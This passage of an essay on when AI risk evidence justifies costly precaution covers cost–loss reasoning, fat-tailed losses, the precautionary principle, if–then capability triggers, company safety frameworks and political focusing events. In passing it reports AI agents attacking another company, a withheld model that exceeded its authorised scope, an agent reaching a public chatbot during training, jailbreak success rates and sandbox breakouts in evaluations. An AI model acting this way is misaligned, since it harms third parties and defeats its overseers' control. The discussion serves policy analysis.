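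How fast people learn, compared with how fast the harm approaches, is perhaps easier to judge than γ. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. Under realistic assumptions about the climate, it reports, the risk of irreversible harm usually outweighs the value of waiting to learn more. No comparable body of estimates exists for AI. Weather forecasters face a smaller version of the problem whenever another forecast is due before they must act. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost–loss rule to that choice and finds that the answer depends on "probabilities of probabilities", meaning how likely the next forecast is to show a different chance of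 bad weather. Similarly, an official would need to know how likely the next round of AI tests is to change her estimate of the risk. If no likely result would change her decision, she has no reason to wait.

Some knowledge about AI comes only from building and using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a dangerous technology that people can learn about either by developing it, which is irreversible, or by waiting, which means forgoing its benefits. The model supports a limit on the pace of development that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, rather than a fixed ban. Such a limit works regardless of the firm's preferences or how the firm learns.

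The paper also says that the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments now "seems premature", because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. What people learned is a good reason, but the lack of harm is a weak one, and not only because of the attacks by AI agents later in 2026. If the chance of a disaster had been 5%, no disaster would have followed in 19 cases out of 20, so the lack of one shows little about whether the risk was worth taking.

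### Weitzman's argument about extreme losses

So far L has been a single number, but the loss from a disaster could vary in size. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst and least likely losses may matter more than all the others combined.

As a simplified example, suppose an AI disaster has a 10% chance of costing at least $1 trillion, and the chance halves each time the loss doubles, to 5% for at least $2 trillion, 2.5% for at least $4 trillion, and so on. Losses between $1 trillion and $2 trillion then have a 5% chance, so they add at least $50 billion to the average loss. Losses between $2 trillion and $4 trillion also add at least $50 billion, because they are half as likely but at least twice as large. Each further doubling adds at least another $50 billion, so the average has no upper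 limit unless the loss itself has one. If the chance instead falls by three-quarters with each doubling, these losses add between $150 billion and $300 billion to the average, even if there is no limit on how large a loss can be. The first case has a *fat tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. Nobody has observed AI disasters of this size, so no data could distinguish the two cases.

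Weitzman explained why such tails might be common. Even if outcomes follow an ordinary bell curve, people have to estimate its width from limited data, and the true curve may be wider than the data suggest. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely and gives the curve a fat tail. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, there is no limit to what people should be willing to give up now to make the future slightly more secure. He called this the "dismal theorem". More data make the tail thinner but never remove the problem.

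Weitzman avoided the infinity by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, and he tied that limit to the value of preserving civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on the limit, and nobody knows how to set it. William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem needs special assumptions about both the tail and people's dislike of ruin, and that together these imply people would pay absurd amounts to avoid minute risks. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense for the harm of losing one more dollar to be infinite. If that harm is finite, the theorem no longer holds, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

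The critics seem right that the theorem can't tell a government how much to spend. But Weitzman's warning about ordinary estimates still holds. An analyst who leaves out extreme outcomes because no data cover them in effect gives them a probability of zero, which the lack of data doesn't justify. The warning applies to AI at least as well as to climate, where scientists have physical models and a long record of temperatures. It also applies to the benefits of AI, which may have an uncertain upper tail.

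### Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle has many versions, including one in European Union law. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong version, under which nobody may take a step that might cause serious harm until somebody has shown that it is safe. He argued that this version is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

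Suppose a new AI model might help someone make a biological weapon but might also help researchers find a vaccine. Releasing the model and withholding it could both lead to deaths, so the strong principle forbids both. Releasing it only to approved laboratories carries some of each risk. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives an answer because they notice one of the risks and overlook the others.

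The cost–loss rule avoids this objection because it counts harm on both sides. The objection applies to people who set a high standard of proof for developers and none for regulators, or the reverse. In her letters, Lofgren came close to requiring proof only from regulators.

Sunstein proposed a limited form of precaution, an *Anti-Catastrophe Principle* for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He thought that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" in these cases, and that regulators need less evidence that the harm is likely. He added that they should still choose the least costly means of achieving their aim.

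This principle is meant for cases where the cost–loss rule can't be applied because p is unknown. But people rarely know too little to give even a rough probability. An official who would be astonished by a catastrophe this year thinks it unlikely, even if she can't say whether its chance is 1% or 0.01%. In the first example she would need to know which, because the $50 billion delay is worth its cost only if the chance is at least 1%. Either probability would more than justify a measure that cost $50 million.

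### The argument applied to AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply Sunstein's principle to human extinction by AI. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all, and that most experts who warn of it do not claim it is probable. They argue that this disagreement can't excuse inaction, because a government that waits for proof may have no chance to act on it. They quote the warning "The proof, we fear, will kill us," which small island states gave about climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled.

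Druzin and colleagues then answer critics of AI regulation such as John McGinnis, who holds that the benefits of AI are certain while there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk. McGinnis would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. This is another appeal to the value of waiting, and it works only if regulators learn enough before the harm occurs. Druzin and colleagues reply that catastrophic risks should be judged by cost-effectiveness rather than by comparing costs and benefits. They point out that Sunstein, on whom McGinnis relies, accepts precaution in such cases.

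They are right about Sunstein, but cost-effectiveness is a limited test. It can identify the cheaper of two kinds of audit that would reduce a danger equally. But because it only compares ways of achieving a given aim, it cannot show that a pause is worth $50 billion. That requires weighing the danger against the cost. Their survey evidence does not give a value for p either. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but researchers can think such a catastrophe is possible and still consider it very unlikely.

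Druzin and colleagues go further on the burden of proof. They find it logical to place it on developers, who hold most of the information, and would forbid AI products until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They are right about the information, as Casper and colleagues' account of Bing Chat suggests, and this supports requiring developers to test and disclose. But nobody fully understands the effects of any important technology before people use it. A government that applied that standard of understanding literally would block almost every new model, including those that might save lives, and would return to the principle that Sunstein thought paralysing.

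The panel that Newsom convened was more moderate. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argues that policymakers need not wait to see a harm if they can predict it reliably. The report gives the example of a nuclear weapon, since nobody has to see one explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. But that is an easy case, because physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from well-tested theory, and no comparable theory connects an AI model's test results to deaths.

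The panel added that if the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, which it was unsure about, the loss from failing to act now would be extremely large. This is a claim about L. The panel did not estimate p, e or C, and did not need to, because the measures it favours are mainly transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. These cost little, so a small probability is enough to justify them. The same evidence might not justify a pause, and the panel took no position on any particular bill.

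### When tiny probabilities justify anything

The most serious objection to this view is that a large enough L makes the other numbers irrelevant. Suppose an official values each human life at $10 million, the kind of figure American agencies use to assess safety rules. The extinction of eight billion people is then a loss of $80,000 trillion. If a $50 billion measure would avert half of this loss, it is worth its cost whenever the chance of extinction is above about one in 800,000. If she also counts 1,000 times as many people who might live in the future, a chance of one in 800 million is enough. No test can show that the chance is lower than that, so she would have to approve the measure whatever the evidence. She would also have to approve every other measure against a similar catastrophe that somebody could describe, and society could not pay for them all.

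Lowering the bar for evidence when the possible loss is large is a serious problem in practice as well as in theory. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that people may exploit a lack of scientific evidence to promote their own interests, and that the principle can serve demagogy or protectionism. For example, a company could describe an extinction scenario involving its competitors' models. An official who consults many speculative estimates and acts on the most alarming will usually have picked one that is too high.

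One common reply is to ignore any danger below a minimum level of plausibility. A purely numerical cutoff works badly. Suppose an agency ignores any model with less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and 20 models come out in a year, each with a one-in-2,000 chance. The agency ignores all of them, although together they carry a risk of about 1%. The estimates are also too uncertain to distinguish a one-in-2,000 chance from a one-in-1,000 chance.

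A better floor would specify the kind of evidence needed. The official could require a credible account of how the harm would happen, with at least one important step that somebody has observed or measured. Druzin and colleagues cite an international maritime tribunal that used a similar standard, "plausible indications of potential risks". AISI's simulated attack would meet this requirement because a model did carry out a dangerous task, but an assertion that a model might destroy humanity would not. This floor excludes arguments that depend on L alone. It doesn't settle what to do about a danger that meets the requirement, and it may exclude a real danger that nobody has thought to test for.

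Another reply is to count the catastrophic risks of the measure itself. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of extinction by three in a million by preventing an accident, but raises it by two or four in a million by giving the lead to a reckless government. A larger L makes both effects more important without showing which is greater. This answers the objection in its purest form, because anyone who cites a tiny chance of catastrophe to justify a measure must also count a tiny chance that the measure causes one. But if several studies point to a danger from the model and only a guess points to a danger from the pause, the studies should count for more. The risks of the measure should have to meet the same floor as the risks of the model, because otherwise an opponent could block any rule by inventing a disaster it might cause.

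The last reply is that cheap and reversible steps should come first. Suppose a programme of independent tests costs $100 million and would avert only 1% of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. The programme is worth funding if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, one-tenth of the chance needed to justify the $50 billion delay. The tests may also produce the information that the official needs to decide about the delay. A mistaken rule is easier to correct if it expires unless the legislature renews it.

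This reply is the most useful in practice, although it avoids the objection more than it answers it. Modest steps are justified at probabilities that people can at least argue about, so nobody has to rely on one chance in 800 million. But these steps may be too slow or too weak. If the danger is close, a reporting duty will only record it. Temporary rules also sometimes become permanent. An official who has ordered the tests and seen alarming results still has to decide whether to hold back the model, using a rough value of p and an honest estimate of how much a delay would help.

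## The view that the trigger should be agreed in advance

Supporters of triggers usually want to agree in advance how to respond to an alarming test result, using an *if–then commitment*. The developer promises to have specified protections in place if an AI model has a specified capability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

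Karnofsky thinks such a promise can suit people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive. Suppose strong protections against misuse would cost $10 billion. One adviser thinks there is a 90% chance that the next few models will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another puts the chance at 2%. They are unlikely to agree to spend the money now, but they might agree to spend it if a model shows the ability. The sceptic expects this promise to cost only $200 million on average, plus the price of the tests. The first adviser expects it to cost $9 billion and thinks it worth the money.

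Both advisers have to accept that the protections would be worth adopting if the ability appeared. Karnofsky assumes this in his example. Someone who thinks delay is futile while competitors carry on would not accept it. A trigger can therefore settle a disagreement about p, the probability of the danger, more easily than one about e, the share of the loss that a measure averts.

### The parts of a trigger

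A trigger needs a capability, a test, a margin of safety, a measure, and someone to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests six capabilities that may deserve triggers agreed in advance. His example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Vague wording can make a trigger useless. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, so an engineer who approves a hundred changes an hour without reading them might satisfy the rule.

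The ideal test of the capability Karnofsky describes would be an uplift study in which novices tried to make a real weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers use substitutes. They can give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of the AI model to see where novices most need help. Karnofsky reported in 2024 that most testers used a much cheaper method, which was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model probably can't replace an expert adviser if it does badly on such questions, and it may be unable to even if it does well.

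Because the tests are easier than the dangerous task, a developer can leave a margin by acting when a model nears the capability, before it clearly has it. The size of the margin depends on how long the protections take to build. Suppose they take six months and the developer tests its models every three months. If the first warning sign appears just after one test, nobody will notice it until the next. The warning sign therefore has to appear at least nine months before the dangerous capability does.

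Karnofsky's example requires a developer to ensure that users reliably cannot get the dangerous advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. Companies' actual commitments have often been looser. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels and possible protections but let the company decide case by case which protections to apply at each level.

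Companies have mostly kept the final decision for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review the company's risk decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Tests usually leave some doubt, so the parties should also agree in advance what happens when a result is unclear. Suppose a trigger covers any model that can take over AISI's simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. The Anthropic model that succeeded in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That rate could easily be below 50%, but it could also be above it, so the developer may release the model if the rule is "act when danger is shown" and must hold it back if the rule is "act unless danger can be ruled out".

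Each rule leads to a different mistake. Suppose that dangerous models succeed in 80% of attempts and harmless ones in 20%, and that testers make ten attempts with each model and apply the same 95% confidence level. Under "act when danger is shown", nobody acts until a model succeeds at least nine times, so 62% of the dangerous models are released. Under "act unless danger can be ruled out", a developer may release a model only if it succeeds at most once, so 62% of the harmless models are held back. With 50 attempts per model, each mistake happens less than 1% of the time.

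Better testing can therefore make the burden of proof matter less, but the burden also affects how good the testing is. If a developer may release its model unless somebody shows a danger, it benefits from a short test. It has a reason to pay for the other 40 attempts if it has to rule the danger out.

The two advisers' agreement is much less likely to hold if the developer has to rule the danger out. The sceptic accepted the trigger because he expected no model to have the ability, but under this rule he might have to pay $10 billion merely because the tests were inconclusive. He has less reason to object when the measure is cheap. Developers have used this rule mainly to add safeguards, as they did for biological weapons in 2025. The rule is harder to defend when it would require a long pause, because a false alarm then costs far more.

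### What a claim of safety assumes

More attempts don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true for a model's failure in tests to be good evidence that it is safe. The testers must have considered every important way the model could do harm. They must also have chosen tasks that any dangerous model would pass. For example, testing whether a model can write an attack program could miss a model that can't write one but can get into the network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Finally, the testers must have gotten the model to perform at its full ability.

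Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. For instance, testers can study a version of the model that has had no safety training, while criminals get only a monitored one. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might find methods that no human has thought of.

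A trigger with a margin needs further assumptions. The warning sign has to come before the dangerous capability, and the gap between them has to be long enough for testers to catch the sign. In the earlier example, somebody would have to show that the gap is at least nine months. Testers also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and predict what those improvements will produce. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could perhaps track these inputs, but that nobody has a record of accurate predictions or a way to estimate the gap.

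They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts checking the justifications. Development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. They believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly would have to halt much of the work on the most capable models now. Anyone who thinks the evidence for a pause is too weak will reject that part of the proposal. The duty to state the assumptions is a process rule that is easy to follow, and a regulator could adopt it without the rest of the proposal.

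A developer can present its assumptions and evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim, such as "novices cannot use this model to make a weapon", into smaller claims that evidence can support. While a model is weak, the developer can argue that it lacks the dangerous capability, an argument that depends on the assumptions listed by Barnett and Thiergart. Once the model has the capability, the developer has to argue that refusals, monitoring and security will prevent the harm. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before release.

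### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set a series of capability thresholds, each triggering stricter safety and security requirements. According to Karnofsky, in 2024 the policy committed the company to pause development and release as needed to meet those requirements. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) covered the change.

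The change has some logic, since a pause by a single company may achieve little or even backfire. But if two equally advanced companies both adopt Anthropic's new condition, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if each would prefer that both pause. The pledge fails in a close race, when companies are also under the most pressure to neglect safety.

Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). It will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. Mynavi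 News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued.

The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. He also did not point to a threshold that the next model had crossed. This suggests that a company can accept a delay without a trigger, but outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it resumes too soon.

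### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the company's rules call for halting further development until safeguards that meet a Critical standard are specified.

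On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It had not yet shown that Astra was Critical, but it chose to err on the side of caution. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, while other work continued.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, disclosed a larger slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring also increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

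OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

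OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the dangerous ability, so its case for release depended on the safeguards. It released the model soon afterwards and at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, such as automatic detection of misuse, would stop some of those attempts, but an outsider would need evidence about the whole system to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

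In late October, within two months of the first Critical designation, OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Terra had the protections OpenAI had built for Astra and cost half as much as the model it replaced. OpenAI's example of its use was entering invoices into accounting software.

Meanwhile OpenAI had held back a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In September the company also paused training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during training.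 By December AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Astra line continued after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1.

### Whether the triggers bound the companies

OpenAI's behaviour in August is fairly good evidence that a written threshold can influence a company. OpenAI published bad news about its unreleased product, tightened its security and delayed parts of the work. It might have done the same without the framework, perhaps from fear of lawsuits or another incident, but the framework gave outsiders a standard to hold it to.

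The most expensive steps had other causes as well. OpenAI attributed the August slowdown partly to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company in July. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, but sold GPT-6.1 Terra, which met the Critical threshold. Crossing that threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards and restrict some features, but the company still sold both Critical models.

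The companies acted on their triggers but also weakened them under competitive pressure. OpenAI accepted delays and extra computing costs, while Anthropic withdrew its promise for the situation in which it would be hardest to keep. OpenAI's September pause is a partial exception to this weakening because, according to its leaders, it put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they also complained about having to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

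### Moving the threshold

A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come near the Critical level. The definition of Critical did not change, since OpenAI judged Astra in September by the same two conditions it had published in April 2025.

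OpenAI had already changed its rule for release by then. In 2024 its framework allowed the company to release a model only if the model's risk rating, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. By September 2026 OpenAI was releasing a Critical model on its own judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Both rules take safeguards into account, but an outsider could more easily check a rating on a published scale than the company's own judgement.

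People's sense of what is alarming can also shift without any change to a document. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that appears to deceive or only pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on its list, so companies should pause. The post gives a good reason to write real commitments down early, but it is weak evidence that anyone broke a promise, because nobody made these commitments and a critic writing today can choose triggers that models have already passed.

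Some revisions are improvements. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) recommends releasing imperfect frameworks early and improving them with experience. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for updates as a common part of these policies. A company could make an evasive change easier to spot by stating whether its current model would have crossed the old threshold and applying the new one only to later models.

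A law could prevent a company from changing the rule on its own, and could impose the same rule on its domestic competitors. Amodei's November essay proposes letting authorities block the training or release of a model that reaches a given capability without matching safeguards, and giving independent evaluators access close to that of employees. These evaluators could check whether a company had run its tests properly, but the company could ignore their findings unless an authority had the power to act on them.

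OpenAI proposed shared thresholds on the same day. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal does not settle how the thresholds would be enforced.

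A legal trigger can be weak too. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a US government centre would have to test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This favours the developer when there is doubt about a model, and an understaffed centre would often miss the deadline. Legal definitions also take time. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

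Some critics think any plan to stop at a threshold lets developers get too close to it. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a forum post about a treaty based on if–then commitments, includes the objection that developers would be racing to the brink and hoping to stop. A wide safety margin would answer the objection, but nobody knows how wide it would have to be. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would instead ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But to enforce the ban before such a system existed, officials would still need a test for "too powerful", a margin of safety and a rule for unclear results.

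## The view that only a visible event persuades

A trigger doesn't restrain anyone until a company or legislature adopts it, and many people doubt that legislatures will adopt an expensive one while the danger is only predicted. They expect test reports and expert letters to change few votes, and think something has to go visibly wrong first. Much of the evidence on this comes from floods, hurricanes and industrial accidents.

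### How an event changes what governments discuss

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, policy ideas and the political mood each develop at their own pace, and that a new policy becomes likely when somebody joins the three during a short "window of opportunity". A *focusing event*, such as a plane crash, can open the window by drawing sudden attention to a problem. Aviation produces more focusing events than road travel, even though flying is safer than driving, because a plane crash kills many people at once.

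Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition of a focusing event to one that is sudden, rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise.

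A dangerous test result has almost none of these features. It has no victims and no location to film, and specialists usually learn about it before the public does. This is probably the best reason to think evidence of an extrapolated risk will not persuade on its own. But Kingdon thought a change in an indicator, such as the unemployment rate or the crime rate, could open a policy window too. A measure of AI capabilities might do the same, although few voters follow one now.

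In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he describes as work in progress, Birkland calls his earlier theory too mechanistic. He had assumed that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer, so that officials learn from it and fix them. He now thinks that people can interpret an event in many ways, and that it doesn't guarantee any change in policy.

The hijackers of September 2001 carried weapons through airport checkpoints and entered unlocked cockpits. Congress addressed both weaknesses, but it also quickly passed the Patriot Act, which included many provisions the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not begin until more than a year later. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else, while Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and funding for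 school security, which were easy to legislate. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did no visible damage, the industry told Congress that the plant's backup systems had worked.

In the first two cases, the event created pressure to act, and the result depended heavily on which proposals were ready and which Congress could pass. An AI disaster could therefore persuade legislators to adopt a costly measure that does little about the cause of the disaster. People who want a particular rule have reason to draft it early, even if they are sure nobody will vote for it yet.

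### What voters reward

A politician who prevents a disaster may get no credit, because nobody sees what did not happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county-level data from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, with spending on preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

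Their basic model of the vote was

V = county effect + year effect + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₀

where V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party and V₀ is that party's percentage in the previous election. D, R and P are disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending per person in the three years before the election, all on a logarithmic scale. The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the year effect removes national conditions such as the state of the economy. So β₂ and β₃ show whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there was higher than usual for that county.

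Relief spending helped the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Relief spending was not random, since counties that had supported the president's party received more of it, but the result held when Healy and Malhotra controlled for income, race and other federal spending.

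They also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with a 0.105% fall in disaster damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth about $49 million, compared with $6.7 million in extra spending. Each additional dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.

Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, which together make each cycle's saving worth about 0.68 times the one before. The total value of a dollar is then

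$7.37 × (0.68 + 0.46 + 0.31 + …) ≈ $15

The $15 figure is often quoted without its uncertainty. The standard error on the 0.105% implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives expert estimates of $4 to $15. The $15 is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Even $3 is a good return, but a president who wanted only to be re-elected would have had no reason to pursue it.

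The study seems to support the view that people pay for safety only after a disaster. But Healy and Malhotra also separated payments to individuals from spending on shared goods, such as clearing debris. The table uses their estimates to show the effect of raising each kind of spending from $1 to $10 per person.

| Federal spending | Change in the president's party's vote (percentage points) | 95% range |
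|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Relief spent on shared goods | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |
| Preparedness spent on shared goods | −0.17 | −0.46 to +0.12 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | −1.94 to +1.50 |

Voters rewarded cheques sent after a disaster, but they did not detectably reward either clearing debris afterwards or building flood defences beforehand. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward a cheque sent before a disaster. The study therefore can't show whether voters ignored preparedness because it came too early or because it gave them no money. A rule on AI would give voters no money directly, whether Congress passed it before or after a catastrophe.

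Two other explanations fit the data poorly. If voters had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have counted for more, but its effect was about the same. Voters also gave no credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president to thank is not the main problem. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not rule out that voters never heard about the projects.

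Most disasters did not lead to more preparedness either. Damage in a county did not significantly predict later preparedness spending there. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was an exception, and helped persuade Californians to approve $4.1 billion for flood control a year later. But concern faded in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the drop, but the drop is so large that the wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

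### Whether an AI warning shot would work

Some people who want to limit AI development hope for a warning shot that will alarm the public. Others who want an immediate halt to work on the most advanced systems think it is a mistake to wait for one. They argue that an incident would lead to a halt only under several conditions. It would have to be sudden, surprising and shocking, and come early enough to leave time for a response. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against AI development instead of demanding more AI for protection. Somebody would also need to have a workable policy ready.

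An engineered pandemic would shock people, but they might never blame AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that an AI model had helped someone design a virus would be even harder. The culprit could have spread the work over several models and accounts, and a developer might have deleted the records or might want to hide them. Governments would probably also use AI to search for a vaccine, which would make the technology seem more necessary.

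A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI. Whether people noticed it would depend on what stopped working. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the shutdown that followed caused petrol shortages and panic buying. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it got little attention outside the security world. If AI attacks get worse gradually, people may get used to them. Organisations also usually respond to an attack by buying better defences, which increasingly use AI.

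If each of the seven conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, an incident would meet all of them only 8% of the time. This figure understates the chance of a successful warning shot, because the conditions tend to occur together. An attack that closed every hospital in a city, for example, would be shocking, sudden and surprising. There may also be many incidents, and only one has to meet all seven conditions. The judgements about each kind of incident are informed guesses by people who already want a halt, so they are more useful for understanding how a warning shot could fail than for estimating how often it would.

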